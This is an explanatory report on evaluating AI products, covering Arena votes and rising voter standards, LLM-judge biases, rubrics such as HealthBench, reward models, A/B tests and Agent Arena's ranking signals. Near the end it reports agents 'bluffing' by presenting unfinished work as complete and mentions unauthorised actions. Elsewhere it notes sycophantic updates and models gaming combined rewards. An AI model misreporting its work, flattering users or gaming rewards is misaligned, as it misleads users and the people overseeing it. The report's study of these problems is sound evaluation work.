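The same average preference can mean different things. Suppose version B of a product wins 54% of votes against version A. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards B, or 54% of users may always prefer B and 46% always prefer A, in which case releasing B would make the product worse for almost half of them. The team can tell these cases apart by asking each person to judge two pairs. A person's two votes will agree only about half the time if everyone leans slightly towards B, but will always agree if users have fixed preferences. Real results will fall somewhere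 in between. If many people are consistent, the team could offer a setting instead of choosing one version for everybody.

### Rising standards

Tastes can also change over time. Users often complain that an AI assistant has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but an unchanged model might also disappoint people who have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used Arena's records to separate these explanations. Arena's voters could choose an answer, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. The last option is an absolute judgement, because voters compare the answers with their own standard and not just with each other.

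The researchers kept only votes between models that had not changed, either because the vendor had published a dated, fixed version or because anyone could download the model's final weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024. They then fitted

both bad = α + β × months + prompt characteristics + error

where "both bad" is 1 for such a vote and 0 otherwise. Each pair of models has its own α, which absorbs how good or bad those two models are. The coefficient β therefore measures how verdicts on the same two models changed over time. The main estimate leaves out the prompt characteristics, which the researchers added as a check.

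The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking was much steadier. In 2024, when voters did choose between the answers, the rate at which they chose the stronger model changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. This fits a simple account in which voters reject both answers if even the better one falls below some threshold. If the threshold rises, more pairs fail, but voters can still see which answer is better. The ranking was less stable in the first months of the data, when there were few votes and few models, and the stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points.

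Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise:

| Possible explanation | Votes they used to test it | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | All votes, adjusted for the prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| People asked harder questions | Easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Companies changed how they ran the models | Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
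| The website changed | Votes compared only within periods between page changes | 1.03 |
| Different people were voting | The same voter, over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Different people were voting | The same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise shrank in some of these tests but never disappeared. The chance that a person's first vote was "both are bad" also rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they started voting. Seeing an unusually strong model in one battle did not make people harsher in the next, so the change looks gradual.

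The same-voter comparisons are good evidence against the idea that Arena simply attracted more critical voters, although a "voter" in the data is a network address, which several people may share. The evidence on whether questions got harder is less complete. The records label each prompt's topic and difficulty but don't contain its text, so people may have learned to ask for more in ways the labels don't capture. The data also can't show why standards rose, because the average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, and its effect can't be distinguished from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months.

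The average model of August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average model of May 2023, but across the whole site, voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles at the end of that period, up from 19.4% at the start. That would make sense if better models raised voters' expectations.

### Correcting with frozen references

Of eighteen unchanged models with enough votes, seventeen showed a significant rise in "both are bad" verdicts, so anyone tracking each model separately would have wrongly concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated how far verdicts had shifted each month on pairs that did not include a given model, and subtracted that shift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

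The correction works whether voters became pickier or their questions became harder, because either change would affect all the models. For the same reason, its success does not show which happened.

Satisfaction scores have the same problem, since a thumbs-up or a rating out of five is also an absolute judgement. Suppose an assistant's answers get a thumbs-up 80% of the time in January. The company releases a new version in the spring but keeps a random 5% of its users on the January version. In June, the new version gets a thumbs-up 78% of the time and the January version 74%. The new version is 4 points better by June's standards, but its score is below January's 80% because people's ratings of the unchanged version fell by 6 points.

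The frozen version has to run in the same period and with comparable users, or the comparison fails. It also answers the questions users ask in June rather than the ones they asked in January. To hold the questions fixed too, the company can show raters the same stored prompts and answers every few months and see whether the scores drift. Chen and colleagues recommend this stricter check.

The company should still keep the uncorrected figure. If customers expect more in June than they did in January, a product that satisfied them then really does satisfy fewer of them, and some may leave for a competitor even though the new version is better than the old one.

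## Can a language model or a written rubric replace human judges?

Human votes take days to collect, so many teams use an LLM judge instead, which also costs much less. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) spent $77.81 to have two language models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

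A language model's judgments are also repeatable if the team keeps the model's version and prompt fixed, whereas Arena's voters become pickier over time. If the vendor updates the model, the team should use the new one to rescore the old product version's answers too.

Some judges read usage records instead of finished answers. Arena, for example, uses one to detect failed commands in AI agents' sessions.

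### Setting up a judge

The main part of an LLM judge is its prompt, which contains the user's request, the answer or answers, and instructions on what to look for and how to report the verdict. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the judge is given two anonymous answers and either picks the better one or rates them about equal. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. An answer wins if both verdicts favor it, or if one favors it and the other is a tie. If the verdicts favor different answers, the result is a tie.

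Swapping the order of the answers corrects for position bias, but not for a judge's bias towards longer or shorter answers. Soumik tested five judge models in *Judging the Judges* and found that position bias never exceeded 0.04, while style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Three of the models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A team therefore can't assume that its judge has the same bias as someone else's.

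Pairwise judging works well for choosing between two versions. A team that wants to follow one product over time, or to find its worst answers, needs absolute scores, which are harder to give consistently. Yang and colleagues' two judges scored every answer from 0 to 10 in quarter-point steps. They agreed exactly on only 16.7% of the answers and differed by more than half a point on 28%. A half-point difference on a single answer therefore means little, although an average over hundreds of answers can still reveal a difference of that size.

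### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a judge, a team can have people label a sample of outputs and compare the labels with the judge's verdicts. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 100 customer-support replies as pass or fail:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 70 | 10 |
| Person fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 replies, which sounds good. But each of them passes 80% of the replies, so they would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated. Both would pass a reply 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, for a chance agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two achieve:

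κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every reply without reading it would also agree with the person on 80 replies, but its kappa would be 0.

The table shows that this judge catches only 10 of the 20 bad replies, and that half the replies it fails are good. These errors also make improvements look smaller. The judge passes 87.5% of good replies and 50% of bad ones, so if a new version raises the true share of good replies from 80% to 90%, the judge's pass rate rises only from 80% to 83.75%. A team that knows the two error rates can correct for this if the new version's mistakes are as easy for the judge to spot as the old one's.

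The error rates are uncertain too. With only 20 bad replies in the sample, the true share that the judge catches could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Labelling more bad replies would narrow that range. The team should also set aside some of the labelled replies and not use them while adjusting the judge's prompt.

Raw agreement can also understate how good a judge is. Soumik's best judge reached only 71.0% agreement, but its kappa was 0.549, higher than in the invented example, because chance agreement was only about 36%. Yang and colleagues cite 81–82% agreement between two people on MT-bench, and 80–85% between GPT-4 and people. A judge that agrees with a person as often as another person does may be about as good as the labels allow.

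Even kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one version. Suppose people prefer version B in 45 of 100 pairs and version A in 55, and the judge disagrees with them on 20 pairs. If it disagrees at the same rate whichever version people prefer, it picks B in about 47 pairs and A still wins. If it picks B in all 20 disagreements, perhaps because B writes longer answers, it picks B in 65 pairs overall and gets the winner wrong. Kappa is about 0.60 in the first case and 0.61 in the second.

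*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) gives a similar warning after finding that three of its four judges had a length bias and the fourth did not. Measuring only agreement with people could have hidden that difference. A better check looks at the pairs on which a suspected bias would matter. *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI-written data-science reports, tests three judges against 500 human votes and separately examines the pairs in which one report has better figures and the other is more correct.

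### Do judges favour their own answers?

An LLM judge may also favor its own responses. In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's responses in 40% of its comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%.

The comparison with people matters because a strong model's answers are often better, so it should often prefer them. To separate merit from bias, Chen and colleagues used mathematics, coding and factual questions, for which a program can check the answers, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When the model Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom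 the wrong one in the pair.

The 86% still doesn't prove that the judge favours itself. A model that failed to solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and measured

self-preference = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

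When judging answers to AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning. It gave other models' inferior answers about 33%, so self-preference accounted for only 4.9 percentage points. For Gemma-2-9B, self-preference accounted for 22.9 of 43.5 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, with other models' inferior answers as the baseline, only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference were still statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.

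Some results even reversed. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* had trained models to recognise their own text and found that self-preference grew with that ability. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the paper's news-summary test with their baseline, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models'.

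The models in that study are old, and on the open-ended tasks other language models judged which answer was inferior. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with their sources hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight did this, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Showing which model had written each answer made the effect slightly smaller.

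Every judge ranks the same answer, so a model gets no advantage in this comparison from writing well. Part of the gap comes from the other judges moving their own answers up, which pushes the rest down. If all eight were equally biased, this would account for about 0.15 of the 1.22 positions. The rest could come from favouritism, from a model applying the same opinions when it writes and when it judges, or from both. For example, a model that rates one drug as the best choice will recommend it, and will later give credit to an answer that recommends it. The other judges might disagree and be wrong, and comparing language models with each other can't show which is right.

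Other tests disagree about whether there is a bias at all:

| Test | How it separated bias from quality | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites* | Compared judges with human experts | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs too high |
| *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) | Subtracted human scores and the average effect of unrelated judges | No detectable preference for the judge's own model family |
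| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) | Controlled for other differences between the texts | Apparent self-preference disappeared |
| Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* | Had different judges score identical stories | Only a slight preference for the judge's own family |

Some model judges probably prefer their own outputs on some tasks, but a raw count of how often a judge picks its own output overstates this bias. The risk for a product team depends on which versions it is comparing. If versions A and B use the same model and differ only in their instructions, a bias towards that model should affect both about equally. If B switches to another company's model and A's model is the judge, the bias could determine which version wins.

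One precaution is to use judges from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) had many models judge one another and reached a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements across 66 models. But a high correlation across a wide range of models doesn't mean the judges can tell two similar versions apart or judge individual answers correctly. If all the judges favour long answers, adding another with the same bias won't help, so a panel still needs to be checked against human judgements.

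### When the judge is a relative

A model can be a biased judge even when it wrote none of the answers. Developers often train a "student" model on text that another model wrote. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour student models when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. They studied three kinds of relation: the judge and the writer are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same model family.

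A company might train a small model on 50,000 support replies written by a large one, then use the large model to judge whether the small one has improved. The small model may have picked up the large one's phrasing and what it usually includes in a reply, along with any skill. Its score would then rise for both reasons, but customers would benefit only from the added skill.

Li and colleagues consider preference leakage harder to detect than previously known biases. An ordinary test for self-preference would miss it because the judge never sees its own answers. The company can reduce the risk by recording which models wrote its training data and choosing a judge from another family. It can also have people compare a few hundred pairs. If the related judge gives the new version a much bigger lead than both the people and an unrelated judge, leakage is a likely reason.

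### Written criteria

When a judge only picks the better answer, the choice doesn't show which criteria made it better. A rubric replaces this overall impression with a written list of criteria. Whoever writes the rubric chooses the criteria, and a person or a language model then checks each one.

A well-known example is OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which consists of 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in all. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets it. The score for an answer is

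score = points for all the criteria the answer meets / total of the positive points available

A hypothetical rubric for replying to someone with chest pain might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for saying what to do until it arrives and 4 for plain language, and subtract 8 for suggesting that they drive themselves to hospital. An answer that recommends the ambulance in plain language but also suggests driving gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points out of 20, or 30%. The points show what the answer got right and wrong, whereas a preference vote would only have recorded that it lost to another answer.

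OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. Physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, so OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians to a typical physician's agreement with other physicians. GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes. That supports using it to check these criteria, but not necessarily the thousands of criteria outside the test.

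When OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025, its model o3 scored 60%, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o. The top score on a harder subset was also 32%. Several generations of models have since replaced o3 and GPT-4o, so these scores are useful mainly as a baseline. A score of 60% doesn't mean 60% of the answers were safe. An answer can lose points by leaving out a minor detail or by giving dangerous advice, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two when they lose the same number of points.

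### What a rubric gains and loses

The main benefit of a rubric is that people can debate the standard before they see which version wins. If a support manager thinks the rubric gives too much weight to friendliness, the company can change the weight and recalculate the scores from the same verdicts. The separate verdicts on each criterion also show what to fix, because a version that omits the refund deadline needs a different fix from one that states it incorrectly.

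Breaking a judgement into parts may make the judge fairer too. Yang and colleagues had models compare answers of nearly equal quality one dimension at a time instead of giving an overall verdict, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Ansari and colleagues found self-preference both with and without a rubric, but they let the judges rank answers by overall clinical judgement even if the ranking contradicted the rubric scores. Their result therefore shows that putting criteria in the prompt is not enough to eliminate self-preference, but it is weaker evidence about cases where the criteria determine the outcome. They also cite Pombal and colleagues, who found self-preference even with yes-or-no criteria meant to be fully objective.

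A rubric gives credit only for the qualities it lists. A rubric for condolence letters might require that they name the dead person, offer help and avoid clichés. A letter could meet all three criteria and still sound impersonal. Adding "sounds sincere" would bring back the subjective judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace. Long answers can also have an advantage, because an answer that mentions everything is more likely to meet each positive criterion. Unless the rubric deducts points for padding, a short medical answer that a patient would read may score lower than a long one.

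A team can look for missing criteria by comparing rubric scores with human votes. If people repeatedly choose the reply with the lower score, someone should read those pairs. The voters may have noticed a quality that belongs in the rubric, in which case the team should add it. They may instead have been swayed by a confident tone, an error that a rubric can help avoid.

### Judges trained on votes

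A developer can train a model on human votes instead of telling a general-purpose model what to look for. This reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer people would choose, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Arena has trained one on millions of its visitors' votes and reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than general LLM judges such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

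The site uses this model to give newly released AI models a provisional score in under an hour. It takes prompts and answers from real battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and uses the reward model to compare each new answer with an existing one. It then fits the usual ranking to these results and people's votes on other models. To test the method, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to April 2026 and tried it on models released later. The provisional ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. It picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points.

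That is impressive, since two models 10 points apart are nearly tied. But the reward model presumably scores longer answers higher, as visitors do, and it needs new votes as visitors' expectations change and better models make subtler mistakes. Arena labels the scores as automatic and updates them when enough human votes arrive, so the reward model provides a faster estimate but doesn't replace the voters.

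### Combining votes and rubrics for images

A reward model can also supply a reward signal, a score used in training to make some outputs more likely than others. For image models, the usual reward model learns from people's choices between pictures. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoRubric-T2I* that such models are expensive to train, hard to adapt and opaque. If a picture generated from the prompt "three red cups on a blue table" gets a low score, the score doesn't show whether the picture is ugly or has only two cups.

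*RubricRL* (2025) writes a checklist for each prompt, with items such as whether the picture contains the right objects. The checklist makes the reward easier to interpret and lets developers decide what matters. But two pictures can meet the same checklist items, such as three cups and a blue table, and people may still much prefer one of them.

In October 2026, Arena described a training method that combines a preference reward based on 5 million votes with explicit rubric-based rewards. The method moved the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard and moved Ideogram 4 past every publicly listed open-source model. Both models improved as judged by visitors' votes, but the preference reward was trained on votes from the same site, so the rankings are weaker evidence that other users would like the pictures more. The rankings also don't show how much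 the rubric-based rewards contributed.

The weight given to each of the two signals can change which output wins. Suppose they are combined in the simplest way, as a weighted average. One picture of the cups scores 0.9 for preference but meets only one of three criteria, while a plainer picture scores 0.7 and meets all three. With equal weights, the plainer picture wins by 0.85 to 0.62. If preference gets 90% of the weight, the prettier picture wins by 0.84 to 0.73, even though it misses most of what was requested.

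*Strong Reward Only* found that combining several rewards doesn't inherently stop a model from learning to raise its score without making better pictures, and that success depends heavily on how reliable each reward is. If the preference model gives higher scores to glossy lighting and the checker miscounts cups, training on both can produce glossy pictures with the wrong number of cups.

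## What do users' actions reveal about quality?

Voters and judges give their opinion of an answer, while users also respond to it by copying it, rewriting it, asking again or closing the window. A product's logs can record these actions for everyone, including people who never vote or answer a survey. But the logs don't show why people acted as they did or what the same people would have done with a different version. An A/B test solves only the second problem.

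### How an A/B test isolates the effect of a change

Suppose a company lets users of its writing assistant switch from version A to version B. Of those who switch, 50% return the following week, compared with 40% of those who stay on A. B may be better, but the people who try new versions are probably the keenest users, and they might have returned just as often with A. Comparing this month's return rate with last month's has a similar problem, because a school term may have started in between.

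In an A/B test, the company assigns users to A or B at random. Each user has two potential outcomes, Y(A) and Y(B), and the company can observe only one of them. It wants to know the average of Y(B) − Y(A) over all users, and it estimates this as

effect of B = average outcome in group B − average outcome in group A

This works because a coin toss doesn't depend on how keen someone is. If both groups had used the same version, they would have behaved alike apart from chance, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions.

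The comparison has to include everyone assigned to each group. If the company looks only at users who sent ten or more messages, the version may have affected who gets counted. A version that drives impatient people away after two messages could then look good because the patient ones remain.

Detecting a small effect takes many users. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of δ four times out of five takes about 16σ²/δ² users per group, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. If 40% of users return, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and detecting a rise to 40.5% takes about 154,000 users per group. Checking many measures also raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 unrelated measures and the usual 5% significance threshold, two identical versions have a 64% chance of showing a significant difference on at least one, so it is safer to choose the main measure in advance.

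### What the usual signals can mean

Even a perfect A/B test only shows that version B caused more or less of some action. The company still has to work out whether that is good news, and most of the usual signals have at least two plausible explanations:

| Action | Encouraging explanation | Discouraging explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer helped | The answer was flattering |
| Return visit | The last answer was useful | The last answer failed |
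| Long session | The user is absorbed in a big project | The user can't get the assistant to do what they want |
| Retry | The user wants more options | The first answer was bad |
| Edit | The draft was worth improving | The draft was full of mistakes |
| Accepted suggestion | The suggestion was right | The user didn't check it |
| Download | The user wants the file | The user is rescuing work from a broken session |

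The last row is a real case. In Arena's Agent Mode, an AI model carries out whole tasks, such as building a website, and saves the files in a workspace. Arena's guide to the mode (2026) describes a special download link, added as a workaround for sessions that become unusable. Users who connect a repository on GitHub, a site for storing code, get their files there and have no zip file to download. A count of downloads would therefore include some failures and miss some successes.

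Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are less ambiguous, but few people give them, and unhappy people may be more likely to. Suppose 90% of 10,000 answers are good, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. That produces 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so only 47% of the ratings are positive. If a new version raises the share of good answers to 95%, the positive share rises to 66%. The ratings correctly show which version is better, but they understate quality and exaggerate the improvement. The ranking could also be wrong if the new version changes who clicks, for example by moving the buttons.

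Leaving is harder to interpret than any click. Someone who closes the window after 20 seconds may have got the answer or given up, and someone who stays away for a month may have finished the job applications they were using the product for or switched to a competitor.

A user's next action can help show what a retry meant. A retry followed by a download probably means something different from a retry followed by "you misunderstood". The company can also ask a small random sample of users whether they got what they came for, then check which patterns of behaviour are more common among those who say yes. It should repeat the check for each version, since a pattern that indicated success in one version may not in another.

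### Time spent and return visits

Companies that sell advertising on their websites have a reason to want long visits. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked. For example, an agent that books a doctor's appointment might do its job without the user opening the app.

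In the same statement, OpenAI said it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Short visits and frequent returns are compatible goals. A return is better evidence of quality than a long session, because the user has had time to find out whether the last answer worked.

But people also return out of habit, or because they like being agreed with. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to a sycophantic AI, so a company that counted only return visits could mistake flattery for improvement. Returns also depend on the task. Someone who uses an assistant to understand a lab result ideally shouldn't need to ask the same question again.

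OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its statement. A few months earlier, it had withdrawn an overly agreeable update that had looked good in its A/B test. The company said it was working on measuring long-term usefulness and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example it showed had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". If a company counted clicks on the second button as praise, it would also count people who just wanted to stop.

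### When a short-term signal can stand in for a long-term outcome

A company can't wait a year before every release to see whether users will still be subscribers, so it uses a surrogate, a short-term signal that stands in for a long-term outcome.

A surrogate obviously has to predict the outcome, but that isn't enough. If S is the surrogate and Y the long-term outcome, the company also needs

P(Y | S, version) = P(Y | S)

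Once the company knows S, knowing which version someone used should not improve its prediction of Y. This holds if the version affects Y only through S and nothing else affects both S and Y. The relation between S and Y, which the company has to learn from older data, must also still apply to the users in the new test.

Suppose 60% of people who accept at least five suggestions in their first week subscribe within six months, compared with 30% of everyone else. Version B raises the share who accept five suggestions from 40% to 50%. If the conditions hold, the overall subscription rate should rise from 42% to 45%. But the extra acceptances may come from a bigger "accept" button, in which case the people who clicked it may be no more likely to subscribe than before. Or B's suggestions may contain subtle errors that users discover a month later. If that lowers the subscription rate among people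 who accept five suggestions from 60% to 50%, the overall rate falls to 40%, even though the surrogate improved.

Short-term outcomes can work well as surrogates for long-term ones. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combined several short-term outcomes to predict a long-term one and tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

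Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported a trial of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Of the 755 patients who got a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who got a placebo. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, the surrogate measure, but caused deaths by another route.

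*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Microsoft wanted more queries and revenue in the long run, but users would presumably have left if it had kept the bug.

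The Bing team's solution was to split the number of queries into parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

More sessions per user is usually a good sign, because people are choosing to come back, while more queries per session is often a bad one, because people are taking longer to finish the same task. An AI assistant's message count can also be split into sessions per user and messages per session. Messages per session is harder to interpret, though, since someone planning a holiday may enjoy sending thirty messages.

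A company can test whether its early metrics predict long-term results by keeping some users on the old version for six months or more. After a dozen such experiments, it can check whether the versions that won in the first week were still ahead at the end.

### What people click on and what they say they value

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts that people see, have a longer record of this problem than AI assistants do. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, explained in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that the company once recommended videos largely by clicks. This rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 YouTube began to use watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also watch videos they later regret, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if the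 rating was four or five. Since few viewers answer surveys, it trained a model to predict the ratings for the rest.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked posts that users preferred. They showed users the posts the ranking had picked for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed, and asked about each one. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which readers said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had picked.

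Stated preferences aren't always the right standard either. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by what people said they wanted, people saw less anger and hostility, but they may also have seen less from the other side. Survey answers can also reflect what people think they ought to like. Still, when clicks and stated preferences disagree, the company learns that at least one of them is a poor guide, which it couldn't have learned from clicks alone.

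Users usually tell an AI assistant what they want, which gives a much clearer standard for judging quality than scrolling through a video feed does. If a user writes "make the chart blue" and then "no, blue", the assistant has probably failed. Arena built its ranking of AI agents on this kind of evidence.

### Agent Arena: ranking models by what happens in real work

A session with an AI agent can run to hundreds of turns, so asking visitors to follow two agents at once and vote is impractical. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, which follows one agent at a time. It ranks orchestrators, the models that decide which tools to use, such as web search or bash (a program that runs typed commands on a computer). The first ranking averaged five signals:

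| Signal | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's final click on a task was approve or disapprove |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise in the user's messages outnumbered complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands it took to get a working one after an error that was the model's fault, with a penalty for giving up |
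| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

Three of the signals come from users. The other two, bash recovery and tool hallucination, come from the computer's responses, which is an advantage because an agent can't improve them by making users like it.

In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code made up 17.5% of the tasks, research 10.8% and planning 10.6%. Arena picks the model at random, so the hard jobs are spread evenly across models, apart from chance. In an ordinary product's logs, people tend to give the hardest jobs to the strongest model, which would make a comparison of models on such varied work unfair. Arena also hides the model's name, as it does in its battles, but here the name stays hidden even after users give feedback.

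This makes Agent Arena an A/B test with dozens of versions. Instead of comparing every pair, Arena compares each model with the average model. For one signal, with M models in the comparison, what Arena calls net improvement is

net improvement of model m = average outcome with m − (1/M) × sum of the average outcomes with each model

Suppose users confirm success on 70% of tasks with model A, 60% with B and 50% with C. The average model scores 60%, so A's net improvement is +10 points. Arena weights the sessions so that each model counts equally in this average. Without the weighting, if A handled three times as many sessions as each of the others, the average would rise to 64% and A's net improvement would fall to +6 points. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, calculates a 95% confidence interval, and averages the signals to get the overall score.

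Like Arena's other scores, net improvement is relative. If a fourth model joined and succeeded on 80% of tasks, the average would rise to 65%, and A's score would fall from +10 to +5 even though A had not changed.

By 13 August 2026, the ranking covered 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions, according to Arena (2026). Claude Opus 5 (High) led with +12.19%, followed by Claude Fable 5 (High) with +12.01% and Claude Opus 5 (Max) with +11.95%. These three were probably too close to separate. If the sessions were split equally, each model would have about 36,600. Even if every session produced a yes-or-no result, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 0.7 points for a signal near 50%. Averaging several signals can reduce that margin, while missing feedback increases it.

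### What random assignment doesn't fix

Randomisation makes the sessions comparable when they start, but users decide later whether to click anything. Suppose models A and B each complete 600 of 1,000 tasks, and 30% of the satisfied users of each model click approve. Of the disappointed users, 30% click disapprove under A but only 15% under B, because B is so slow that many have left by then. Confirmed success, the share of clicks that are approvals, is 180 out of 300 (60%) for A and 180 out of 240 (75%) for B. B therefore appears far better, although the models are equally good at the work. Comparing how often users give any feedback under each model would help to detect this.

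Users can also approve work that isn't finished. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job incomplete but present it as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes this claim will approve the work and may discover the gap a week later, so approvals measure whether a task looked finished when the user clicked. Arena's separate Alignment Index, launched in October, is a useful check on approvals because it covers these deceptive claims, along with unauthorised actions and statements falsely attributed to the user.

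A smaller complication is that Arena may switch models mid-session if a response seems likely to fail. If it credited the replacement with a success, or dropped the session, the results would omit some of a fragile model's failures. The usual safeguard in a randomised trial is to count each session under the model originally assigned to it.

### Why Arena redefined two of the signals

In autumn 2026, Arena changed two of the five signals because they gave models no credit for avoiding mistakes. According to the Arena changelog, the old steerability score counted only what a model did after a user corrected it, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to pass.

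An invented example shows how badly this could mislead. Each model gives 1,000 first answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that users correct | 400 | 100 |
| Corrections that the model then gets right | 320 | 60 |
| Old-style score | 80% | 60% |
| Problems left unresolved | 80 | 40 |
| Share of all turns that satisfy the user | 66% | 87% |

A has the higher old-style score even though it makes four times as many mistakes and leaves twice as many problems unresolved. B's few mistakes may also be on the hardest requests, which would make them harder to fix. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every turn it can judge, so a model gets credit for getting things right the first time. The last row of the table shows a simplified version of this scoring. Arena also gives repeated corrections more weight than a single correction that the model resolves immediately.

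The old bash score had the same fault, because it covered only sessions in which something went wrong. It also counted any working command after an error as a recovery, even an unrelated one, such as listing the files in a folder after a program crashed. From 12 October, Arena counted failures per command instead, so a session without failures improves a model's score. It also renamed the signal bash reliability.

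It also changed how it detects failures. The old rules sometimes flagged a search that correctly found nothing or a test that correctly reported a bug, and they missed some errors inside chains of commands. An LLM judge now reads each command's purpose and result. This method is probably more accurate, but the signal now depends on a judge that needs checking like any other.

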